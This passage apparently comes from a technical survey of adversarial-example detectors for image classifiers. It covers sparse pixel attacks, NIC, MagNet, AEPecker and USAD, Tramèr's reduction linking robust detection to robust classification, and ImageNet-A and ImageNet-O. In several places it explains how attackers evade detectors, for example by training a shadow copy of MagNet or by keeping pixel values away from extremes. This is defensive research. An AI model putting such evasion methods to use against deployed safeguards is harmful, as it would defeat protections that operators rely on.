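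Ma and colleagues trained the checks on normal images alone, so fitting to dense attacks can't explain the result. They explain it by the number of neurons involved. A value check measures how unusual a whole layer's activations are. A dense attack shifts nearly all the activations in the first few layers, and the small shifts add up. A sparse attack alters only a few of the many activated neurons, so the layer as a whole may stay close to normal. For example, if each neuron in the first layer takes its input from a 3-by-3 patch of a CIFAR-10 image, 20 changed pixels can affect at most 180 of the 1,024 positions, leaving at least 82% of the layer's values unchanged.

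The few altered neurons then change which neurons activate in later layers, and the provenance checks detect that change. These checks caught 98% of the L0 examples on CIFAR-10, and adding the value checks caught no more. The argument would hold for a detector with only value checks, but it fails for NIC, which also has provenance checks.

Each attack was tested on only 100 examples, so the true rate behind the 98% could be as low as about 93%. The value checks also had the lower false positive rate, and setting their threshold to flag more images would have narrowed the gap somewhat. It probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the same threshold was enough to catch every FGSM image. The value checks also did worse on ImageNet against an attack that imitates dirt on a lens by adding small black rectangles to a photograph, catching 43% of those images compared with 97% for the provenance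 checks.

The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality did about as well on sparse examples as on dense ones. Its detection rates for the two sparse attacks were 90% and 92%, compared with an average of 90% on CIFAR-10. So changing a few pixels can detectably alter how an image's neighbours are arranged in the hidden layers. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* describes weaknesses in this detector, but they do not depend on sparse changes.

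### Detectors that clean the image first

A denoiser is a network meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classification. Ma and colleagues used a denoiser called MagNet on CIFAR-10. One part of MagNet rejects images that are far from normal ones, and the other adjusts images that are only slightly off so that they look more normal. MagNet caught all the FGSM images but only 76% and 72% of the sparse ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that a denoiser may not remove every altered spot, and is less likely to remove changes confined to a few pixels.

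MagNet has also failed against attackers who switched to another norm. It had resisted high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples with a small L2 size, made by attackers who knew nothing about it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that examples with a small L1 size, made under the same conditions, easily got past MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes but don't limit the number of pixels, so they are not quite few-pixel attacks. Still, the result shows that an attacker who knows nothing about a detector can defeat it by changing how the attack measures size.

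An attacker who knows about MagNet can evade it without changing the norm. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes an attacker who trains a private copy of MagNet, makes adversarial examples that fool the copy, and submits them to the real system.

Feature squeezing has the opposite pattern, detecting 21% of FGSM examples and 98% of L0 examples on CIFAR-10. One of its simplified copies of the image is smoothed by giving each pixel the median value of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attack turns one pixel white, with a brightness of 1, while its eight neighbours are between 0.40 and 0.47. The median of the nine values is within the neighbours' range, so the white pixel disappears from the copy. The classifier's prediction for the copy then differs sharply from its prediction for the original, and the detector flags the image. If an attack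 instead raises all nine values by 0.03, the median also rises by 0.03, and smoothing does not remove the change.

Feature squeezing is well suited to detecting sparse attacks if the attacker doesn't account for it, but Warren He and colleagues evaded it every time with an adaptive attack.

### Looking for the altered pixels themselves

The large changes that let a sparse attack work with so few pixels can also make it detectable. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and counted the altered pixels with very low or very high colour values. The share of altered pixels with these extreme values rose as the attack reduced the number of changes, and reached about 90% at the end. Most of these pixels were also isolated from one another. Zuo and colleagues built a detector, AEPecker,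 to look for this pattern.

AEPecker first makes a repaired copy of the image. It marks very low and very high colour values, for example those below 0.2 or above 0.8. It doesn't mark the high values of pixels that are bright in all three colours, which often belong to the sky, and it ignores marked areas that are too large to be isolated spots. It then fills in each remaining marked value from its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. In one example, an attack changes a pixel's colour values from 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.33, 0.55 and 0.96. AEPecker would mark the 0.96 and replace it with a value based on the blue values nearby.

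A Siamese network, which consists of two identical networks with shared weights, then turns the image and its repaired copy into two lists of numbers. If D is the distance between the lists, the loss in training is

½ D² for a normal image

½ [max(0, m − D)]² for an attacked image

where m is a fixed margin. Training therefore brings the two lists together when the image is normal and drives them at least m apart when it is not.

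On CIFAR-10, AEPecker caught 97.1% of examples from the L0 attack, at a false positive rate of 5.5%. It caught 99.7% of JSMA examples without flagging any of 1,000 normal images. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, but the one trained on JSMA examples also caught 99.4% of the L0 examples, and the one trained on L0 examples caught 98.7% of the JSMA examples.

A version trained on both attacks caught 98.4% of L0 examples and 99.5% of JSMA examples, with a false positive rate of 2.0%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that it outperforms NIC. But their figures for NIC match those its designers published from tests on other networks, so a half-point difference on the L0 attack means little.

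Comparing the two images mattered more than how well the image was repaired. When Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with a reduction in the number of colours, which leaves most of the extreme pixels in place, the Siamese network still caught 99.6% of JSMA examples and 99.4% of L0 examples. Feature squeezing can use the same kind of copy, but it compares only the classifier's predictions. With that copy alone, it caught 4.1% of JSMA examples and 36.5% of L0 examples. One of the Siamese network's inputs is the unrepaired image, so the network may simply have learned to recognise isolated extreme pixels.

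AEPecker shows that ordinary sparse attacks leave a strong trace, which a detector can miss if it measures something else. But other things may leave a similar trace. Croce and Hein compare few-pixel changes to failed pixels in a camera and dirt on a windscreen, and a detector that looks for isolated extreme pixels might also reject pictures with those flaws.

An attacker can also avoid extreme colours. Croce and Hein's less visible attack replaces each colour value x with

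(1 + λσ) x, where −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

Here σ is larger where the neighbouring colours vary more, the attacker chooses λ for that pixel, and κ is a fixed limit. Suppose the pixel in the AEPecker example could change by at most 15%. Its values could rise from 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.37, 0.64 and 0.71. None of these is above 0.8, so AEPecker would not mark the pixel.

Under these limits, the attacker has to change more pixels and fails more often. In one photograph, Croce and Hein had to change 2.7% of the pixels, compared with 0.04% when any colour was allowed. The less visible attack succeeded on 50% to 70% of images with standard networks. Croce and Hein designed the limits to hide the changes from people, but a trained detector might still find a pattern in those changes. As the number of changed pixels grows, the attack also alters more of each layer's activations, which NIC's value checks measure.

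### Testing images in batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, report almost perfect detection of Sparse-PGD, one of the stronger current few-pixel attacks. Their method tests whether a batch of incoming images, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of normal ones. It does not determine whether a single image is adversarial.

USAD uses two statistics, both computed from the classifier's hidden-layer representations φ. One measures how widely a set of images Z is spread:

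V(Z) = 1 − average over pairs of exp(−‖φ(z_i) − φ(z_j)‖² / b²)

where b is a constant that sets the scale of distance. If the average similarity between two normal images is 0.2, V is 0.8 for the reference set. If the images in the incoming batch resemble each other more, with an average similarity of 0.5, V is 0.5 for the batch. The statistic is the squared difference, 0.09. The other statistic comes from adding faint noise to each image 200 times. It compares the way the representations vary in the batch with the way they vary in the reference set. USAD thus combines an idea from the distance and density detectors with one from the noise test.

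To set the threshold, USAD pools the two sets, splits them at random 100 times, and recomputes the combined statistic each time. It flags the batch if the original value is higher than about 95% of the random ones. This keeps false alarms to about 5% of normal batches and requires no attacked images.

USAD flagged nearly every batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images attacked with Sparse-PGD, whether the attack could change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues treated 40 frames of a video as a batch and detected 81.5% of the videos altered by a sparse attack, with no false alarms.

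A batch test can be nearly perfect even if the trace in each image is weak. Suppose a score averages 0 for normal images and 1 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that judges one image at a time would catch only 26% of the attacked images. The average score of 50 images varies much less, so a test on it would catch practically every batch of attacked images. The results for USAD therefore show that Sparse-PGD leaves some trace in the hidden layers, but not that a detector could use that trace to identify a single attacked image.

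USAD also needs a fair number of attacked images in the batch. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with dense PGD attacks, using batches of 50 images and a limit of 4 levels, the detection rate fell to 90% when 40% of the images were attacked and to 35% when 20% were. With a limit of 8 levels and 10% of the images attacked, increasing the batch size from 50 to 1,000 raised the rate from 65% to 96%. But an attacker who sends a single altered image among ordinary traffic would probably go unnoticed. An unusual batch of unaltered images may also set off an alarm, because the test responds to any difference from the reference set.

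The Sparse-PGD examples appear to come from an oblivious attack, which ignores the detector. Zhou and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that lowers the detector's statistic while fooling the classifier, but its L-infinity limit restricts how much each pixel changes rather than how many pixels change. For batches of 50, this attack reduced the detection rate of the spread statistic alone from 100% to 61%. The combined test still flagged every batch of 50 and 82% of batches of ten. Their iterative attacks ran for only five steps, so a longer search might evade detection more often.

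### Sparse attacks designed around a detector

Zuo and colleagues tested AEPecker against a sparse attack that takes the detector into account. They ran the L0 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, repaired the altered image at each step, and checked whether the repaired copy still fooled the classifier. If it didn't, they ran the search again, up to ten times. Only 7% of the attempts produced an image that evaded AEPecker, with fewer than 2% of the pixels changed. In another test, they tried to keep the share of altered pixels with extreme values below 80% and succeeded for 5% of the images.

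These low rates are weak evidence of security. The attack checked the repaired copy but did not follow the gradient of the Siamese network, which makes the decision. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with the detector in its loss function might succeed. Their attack also kept trying to reduce the number of changed pixels, which tends to push the remaining ones towards extreme colours. An attacker allowed to change 50 pixels need not stop at ten, and could use milder colours.

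The main adaptive attacks on the four families were dense. Tramèr and colleagues used an L-infinity limit against both the noise test and the one-per-class ensembles. Ma and colleagues attacked NIC, and Carlini and Wagner attacked kernel density, each with a version of the L2 attack. Success with a dense attack does not show how well a family would withstand a sparse attack designed for it, so that question is still largely open.

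A limit on the number of pixels may help some detectors. An attacker with 20 pixels controls 60 colour values and the choice of positions, whereas a dense attacker controls all 3,072 values, but only within a narrow range. Sixty values may be enough to bring ten logits close to those of a real frog image, which is how a matching attack defeats the noise test. Matching a hidden layer with hundreds or thousands of values would be much harder, so a detector that measures density there could be harder to evade with a few pixels than with many. To evade NIC, the attacker would also have to avoid an unusual switch of class between layers, which sparse attacks not designed to evade NIC mostly failed to do.

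The one-per-class ensembles are probably the most vulnerable to few-pixel attacks, especially when they check the labels of an ordinary classifier, which a few pixels can fool. Their training covered only small changes to each colour value, and they have no known second trace of an attack, like the one in NIC's provenance channel, to compensate for that gap.

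## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Attackers who know about a detector have usually got past it, and adversarial training has made classifiers only partly robust. Tramèr connected these two failures by proving that a robust classifier with a detector can be turned into one that never rejects an input and is equally robust to changes half as large. The reverse is also true, so the two tasks are equally hard apart from the factor of two in distance and a possibly enormous difference in computation.

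### From a detector to a classifier

Let F be a classifier with a detector, so that for every image it gives either a label or a refusal. Suppose that F is robust on a photograph x of a truck at distance ε, so it labels x "truck" and gives no other label to any image within ε of x. The new classifier, G, has to answer "truck" for every image within ε/2 of x. Given an image x′, it works as follows:

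1. Run F on x′. If F gives a label, return it.
2. If F refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that F accepts. Call it u, and return F's label for u.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the truck by at most ε/2, to x′. If F labels x′, the label is right, because x′ is within ε of x. If F refuses x′, the search must find something, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of x′ and F accepts it. G doesn't know which image is the original and may find a different one first. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

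d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

F is robust at distance ε, so it either rejects u or labels it "truck". G uses only images that F accepts, so it outputs "truck".

G is therefore correct wherever F is robust, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least F's robust accuracy with rejection at ε. G is also at least as accurate as F on unaltered images, because it returns F's label whenever F gives one.

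Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages. Unaltered photographs correspond to valid messages, and G corrects errors by searching for a valid message nearby.

In the other direction, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that refuses any image x′ if some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker changes the truck image x by ε, and the detector accepts the result, x′, as a frog. Then every image within ε/2 of x′ has the label "frog", including the one halfway between x and x′. But that image is also within ε/2 of x, so a classifier that is robust on x would have labeled it "truck". Unlike the first conversion, this one lowers accuracy on normal images to the classifier's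 robust accuracy, because the detector refuses an unaltered photograph if the classifier isn't robust on it.

Nobody can run either search in full. If F is robust to changes of up to the usual 8 levels out of 255, G has to search changes of up to 4 levels. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image then has nine possible settings, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search is much faster but may miss the image G needs to find. The proof therefore shows that a robust detector contains enough information to classify robustly, but it does not give a practical way to do so.

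### When distance is a number of pixels

The first proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any true distance, including the number of changed pixels. If u differs from x at some pixel, then x′ differs from x there or u differs from x′ there. If an attacker changes 12 pixels and the search changes 12 more, the result differs from the original in at most 24 pixels, so a detector robust to 24 changed pixels implies a classifier robust to 12. The converse also holds, because changing 12 of the 24 pixels gives the halfway image.

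The search is smaller than in the dense case but still infeasible, with about 10¹¹⁴ ways to choose 12 pixels and their colours. The implication still helps in judging claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 12 pixels, whereas the best network that Zhong and Liu trained kept 63.7% when attackers could change 15.

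The proof does not cover a limit on the size of a single patch, because patch size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding a small patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner produces a change that no single small patch could make.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the reduction mainly to judge how surprising a detector's results are. He imagines two claims about CIFAR-10, one for a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels and the other for a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8 levels. Researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. The second claim sounds more modest, but it implies the first if we ignore how much computation the classifier would need.

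He then checked 14 published detectors. Few of the papers report robust accuracy with rejection, so he usually derived a lower bound by subtracting three error rates from 100%. One detector, by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, mislabelled 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images, rejected 20% of them and missed 19% of adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 4.0, so its robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 56%. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0, where the best known classifier had 10%.

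For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier well beyond the best available. These are the figures for detectors described in earlier sections:

| Detector | Images and limit | Implied by the published results | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
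| NIC | CIFAR-10, 4 levels | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, 2 levels | at least 68% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20 levels | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that the attacks were too weak, since most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Raghuram and colleagues also claimed robustness on MNIST at an unreasonably large L2 distance of 8.9. This is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker within that limit could replace a typical digit with another one.

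The noise test is one of the two detectors that passed the check, yet matching attacks later reduced its detection rate to zero. Its 66% figure evidently comes from the adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues ran themselves. Their results against ordinary PGD would have given about 95%, and the detector would have failed. The check can therefore identify suspiciously strong claims, but passing it doesn't show that a detector works.

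The reduction also fits results for certified defences, which don't depend on the choice of attack because they come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit succeeds. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. When the limits were doubled to 8 and 16 levels, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that this agreement means less than it seems to, because someone with unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every image.

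### What the factor of two is worth

Because of the factor of two in distance, refusing some inputs can still help somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the best classifiers had about 79% robust accuracy at a distance of 4 levels and about 67% at 8. A detector could therefore reach 79% at 8 levels, 12 points more than the best classifiers at that distance, without implying a better classifier than those that already existed.

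*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* describes a practical version of the converse construction, called consistent prediction-based rejection. It uses PGD to look for a different label within a small radius of the incoming image, and refuses the image if it finds one. If the system accepts a wrong label at distance ε and the radius is r, the classifier must already be wrong somewhere at distance ε − r, provided PGD has not missed anything. The paper tests this rule on adversarially trained classifiers, with attacks that look for images whose wrong label survives the PGD check. These are the robust accuracies with rejection:

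| Rule for refusing | MNIST, limit 0.3 | MNIST, limit 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | CIFAR-10, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 91.6% | 0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Inconsistent label nearby | 96.1% | 90.4% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

The argument predicts the large gain on MNIST. The classifier had trained on changes of up to 0.3, and the radius was 0.1, so an accepted error at 0.4 required an error at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the radius was only about 1.4 levels, chosen so that the system rejected about 5% of the normal images it would have labelled correctly. An accepted error at 8 levels therefore required an error at 6.6, which is not much harder to find. A radius of 4 levels would give the full benefit of the theorem, but the system would then reject many more normal photographs.

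A method's score can also depend heavily on being allowed to refuse slightly changed images without penalty. Another method in the same comparison, which trains a network to be less confident about attacked images, scored 27.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. Its score fell to 0% when refusing images changed by less than 0.4 levels counted as an error, while the consistency rule's score stayed at 56.7%.

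### Computation, weaker attackers and other ways out

The gap in computation is harder to assess. A detector that implied a very robust but impractical classifier would be less surprising if extra searching could make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it could, because robustness seems to be limited by data. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they trained on but do much worse on new ones. The constructed classifier G uses no more training data than the detector did, and does its extra computation only when it labels an image.

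Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are artificial tasks for which no efficient method can learn a robust classifier. The reduction would turn an efficient detector for one of these tasks into an inefficient classifier, so it does not rule out such a detector. Recognising photographs is probably not one of these tasks, since people do it easily even when the photographs are slightly altered.

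Computation at the time of use can matter in theory. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task in which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the input withstands attackers who would defeat any fixed model built with the same training budget. The extra computation is roughly the square root of what training takes. Their proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. For classification, they proved that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computation, then either some defence withstands every smaller attacker or a single attack fools every smaller defender. Neither result compares detection with classification under a distance limit, so neither answers the question that the reduction leaves open about images.

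The reduction also doesn't apply to detectors meant for weaker attackers, because it assumes that F handles every image within ε, not just those an attacker is likely to find. Suppose a detector stops 99% of images from an oblivious PGD attack. It may still accept some image near the truck as a frog. PGD might never produce that image, but G's exhaustive search could find it and return the wrong label. Such a detector doesn't imply a robust classifier, so the proof doesn't rule it out, and it may be useful to an operator whose attackers know little.

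In another provable case, the attacker can move an image's representation only in certain randomly chosen directions. According to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Balcan and colleagues showed that every classifier without a reject option is vulnerable to this attacker, but a classifier that can reject inputs need not be. This does not contradict the reduction, because the attacker is limited in direction rather than distance.

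F must also judge each image separately by a fixed rule, which excludes batch tests such as USAD and systems that learn from the images they receive. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used the converse construction to design a system of the second kind, which sees the incoming images, unlabelled and possibly altered, before it settles on a classifier. They proved that, for two-class problems, adding refusal can let such a system tolerate changes three times as large. The guarantee applies only if the system finds a suitable classifier, which it may not. A practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. This is still below the 79% that the converse construction would give with unlimited computation.

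### Training the classifier and the refusal rule together

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, respond to the reduction by changing which images the system refuses. An adversarially trained classifier labels about half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so refusing all of them would discard those correct labels. Their system is designed to refuse the images it would mislabel, whether or not anyone has altered them.

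They compare the confidence c, which is the highest probability that the network gives to any class, with the true confidence, which is the probability that it gives to the right class. When c is above 50% and the network's label is right, the true confidence equals c, so it is also above 50%. If the label is wrong, the true confidence must be below 50%, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Whenever c is above 50%, the two numbers together therefore separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly.

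Nobody knows the right class when the classifier is in use, so Pang and colleagues attach a small network to its last hidden layer. This network outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and they use adversarial training to make the rectified confidence, c · A, match the true confidence. Ideally, A is 1 when the predicted label is right. If the classifier gives an altered image of a truck 80% for frog and 15% for truck, A should be 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19.

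The separation survives some error in A. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the label is wrong, then

c · A ≤ (1 − c) + c · ξ/2

The right-hand side is below ½ whenever c is above 1/(2 − ξ), which is about 67% when ξ = 0.5. At that ξ, A could be as high as 0.44 for the altered truck, giving a rectified confidence of 0.35. For a correctly labelled image with the same confidence, A would be at least 0.75 and the rectified confidence at least 0.60.

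The difficulty remains because A has to be accurate on the image the attacker chooses. Pang and colleagues argue that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification problem with 20 classes, so 70% to 90% of test images might meet the condition. But they note that keeping A accurate for every image within the attacker's limit amounts to training a certified classifier. In one of their tests, the guarantee covered only about half of the adversarial examples.

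The measured gains were small. Pang and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of correctly labelled images and attacked only the classifier, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels. Among the CIFAR-10 images that the system accepted, 58.2% had the right label, compared with 57.3% when it used ordinary confidence to decide which to accept. In a similar test with a weaker attack, a hypothetical rule that used the true confidence would have reached 88.8%.

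They also ran adaptive attacks with five objectives, and report that their rule still did better than the alternatives. In another test, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would fool both the classifier and the refusal rule. It averaged 3.28, compared with 0.87 for the classifier alone. But the altered image had to score above the median training image. Half of the training images would fail that standard, so an attacker in practice could probably succeed with a smaller change.

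*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports a less favourable result from an independent test with stronger adaptive attacks. At 8 levels, this method had 48.8% robust accuracy with rejection, compared with 50.0% for refusing images with low confidence and 56.7% for the consistency rule. The test used 1,000 images, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the learned rule helped.

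### A verifier trained with activation signatures

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train only the verifier, the second network that checks the classifier's labels. Like asymmetrical adversarial training, their method runs an attack during training. It also tries to make the attacked images produce normal activations in the classifier's hidden layers.

They begin by building a signature for each class. From the classifier's last eight large layers, they select up to 256 activation values that best distinguish genuine frogs, for example, from images an attacker has turned into frogs. The signature records the median and spread of each value among genuine frogs. PGD then takes seven steps, within 8 levels, to find an altered truck u that minimises

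L(f(u), frog) − L(g(u), truck) + 0.05 · S(u, frog)

Here f is the classifier, g is the verifier and L is the usual classification loss. S is large when u's activations are far from the frog signature, or closer to another class's. The first term makes the classifier label u "frog", the second lowers the verifier's probability for "truck", and the third makes the change harder to detect by comparing u's activations with the signatures. The verifier is then trained to label u "truck", while a further term keeps its probabilities on normal images close to the classifier's. In use, the system needs only the two networks, not the signatures.

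The system's resistance to attack comes from the adversarial training. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in a single training run. Averaged over three runs, adding the signatures made detection worse, lowering the AUC from 83.2% to 79.1% and raising the share of adversarial examples that got through from 51% to 57%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on normal images. They may weaken the training attack, because part of the permitted change is used to imitate activations instead of to fool the verifier.

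The verifier's results easily pass the plausibility check. The classifier labels about 93% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier stops about 43% of the attacks at 8 levels, so robust accuracy with rejection is at most about 40%. That implies a classifier with 40% robust accuracy at 4 levels, about half of what adversarial training had already achieved. The true figure is probably lower, because each attack in the test aimed for one wrong class chosen in advance, and a real attacker could try all nine.

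## Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers and detectors

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that someone selected because classifiers mislabel it. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

An attacked photograph is a slightly altered copy of an original that the classifier usually labels correctly. A natural adversarial example has not been altered, so there is no change to measure or limit. Unlike an image of random noise, it shows something a person can label. It also differs from a picture of something outside the classifier's list of classes, for which every available label is wrong and the system can only be right by refusing to choose one.

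A detector that accepts an unaltered photograph is correct, even if the classifier then mislabels it. The usual measures count any refusal of an unaltered image as an error, even when the classifier would have mislabeled it.

### Selecting photographs by their effect on a classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues built two collections. For ImageNet-A, they chose 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse, because mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a more serious error than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded user-labelled photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.

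Next they ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly, or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx. Finally, they picked out by hand the clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

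For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, from which they chose 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in all, and they estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% of them correctly. Because the photographs were chosen for their difficulty, results on ImageNet-A are a poor measure of how often an ordinary photograph fools a classifier.

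ImageNet-O tests whether a system rejects images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet, and removed every image in ImageNet's thousand standard classes. From the rest they kept images that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, and chose 2,000 of them by hand. They include pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for example, which has no class in ImageNet, although triceratops does. Earlier tests had mostly used images very different from ImageNet's, such as textures or synthetic blobs, and simple image statistics are enough to tell some of those apart from ImageNet images.

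### Scores then and now

Ordinary classifiers label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes of ImageNet-A correctly. These are some of the original results on the selected images:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Detection score on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% | not given |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.4% | 21.9% |
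| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152, with a different internal design | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

The detection score is the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. Guessing gives 16.7%, because the test mixes the 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 normal ones. The detector treats low confidence as a sign of an unknown class. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same rule to select images that would defeat it on a ResNet-50, so that network's score of 16.2% is partly a result of the selection. But DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used in the selection, scored 16.1%.

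Three other detectors had little success on ImageNet-O. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3%. A network that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated scored 16.2%, the same as without this extra task. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability was slightly worse on average across more than ten networks.

Classifiers have since become far better at labelling ImageNet-A. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) labels 92.6% of it correctly, slightly above the estimate for the graduate students. That model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. SigLIP 2, a similar model, reached 90.5% in the same comparison. The network in *DINOv3* (2025), which was trained on images without captions or labels, reached 86.9% with a simple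 classifier trained on its representations.

Small models are still much less accurate. The smallest *Perception Encoder* model, whose image network has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest model's, labels 62.4% of ImageNet-A correctly. Newer models are not always better. In September 2026, Huang, Hu and colleagues reported in *IronViT* that two versions of a mid-sized network designed for many tasks scored 82.0% and 79.9%, compared with 90.2% for the Perception Encoder model of similar size.

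None of these three comparisons includes ImageNet-O, and the results on ImageNet-A don't show whether the models can tell when an image belongs to an unknown class. ImageNet-O is also hard to use with these models. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because that training set includes the supposedly unknown classes. A model trained on billions of captioned pictures has probably also been trained on images of classes such as *Tyrannosaurus*.

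Selecting questions against current models still finds failures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote questions that are easy for people, some with pictures. They kept a question as a starting point only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and then added close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The filter was much milder than the one for ImageNet-A, which removed a photograph if either network got even one crop right. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, used a stricter filter, rejecting any question the models could answer. The best score on it still rose from 8.3% in January 2025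 to 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

### What would make each kind of detector fire

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test any of the four families of detector on their photographs, so most of what follows is inference from how each family works. In places, measurements on ordinary mistakes or on classifiers support it.

A detector tuned to accept normal photographs must also accept most of those the classifier mislabels. Suppose a classifier mislabels 19 of every 100 normal photographs, and a detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags five of the 100, so even if all five are mislabelled, it catches only five of the 19 mistakes, or 26%.

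The results of Roth and colleagues come close to measuring how often the noise test catches unaltered images that the classifier mislabels. Their wide ResNet mislabelled 3.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the test flagged 0.2% of unaltered images. If the 0.2% figure covers the mislabelled images too, the test caught at most about one in twenty of them.

This fits how the test works, since a natural adversarial example contains no delicate combination of pixel changes for the noise to disrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. If a classifier labels a photograph "nail" because of a wooden background, faint noise won't hide the wood, so the label probably won't change. The test might still catch some photographs that the classifier labelled with low confidence.

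NIC's channel checks detect unusual activations, or an unusual change of class from one layer to the next. A photograph with a familiar background may produce neither. Many training photographs of nails presumably show wood, so a photograph of something else on a wooden board could activate the network much as those did, with both early and later layers suggesting a nail. NIC would be more likely to flag the photograph if the early layers responded to the object and the later ones to the background, but only a test would show how often that happens.

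The same reasoning applies to detectors that measure distance or density in the hidden layers. If the network has learned to treat wood as evidence of a nail, a picture containing a lot of wood may have a representation close to those of real nails. The ImageNet-O results are some evidence for this, because confidence and the largest logit are both computed from the last hidden layer and neither worked. But a representation can produce a high logit for a class without lying near that class's training images, so a distance test might catch images that a confidence test accepts. Lee and colleagues designed their Mahalanobis score to detect unknown classes as well as attacks.

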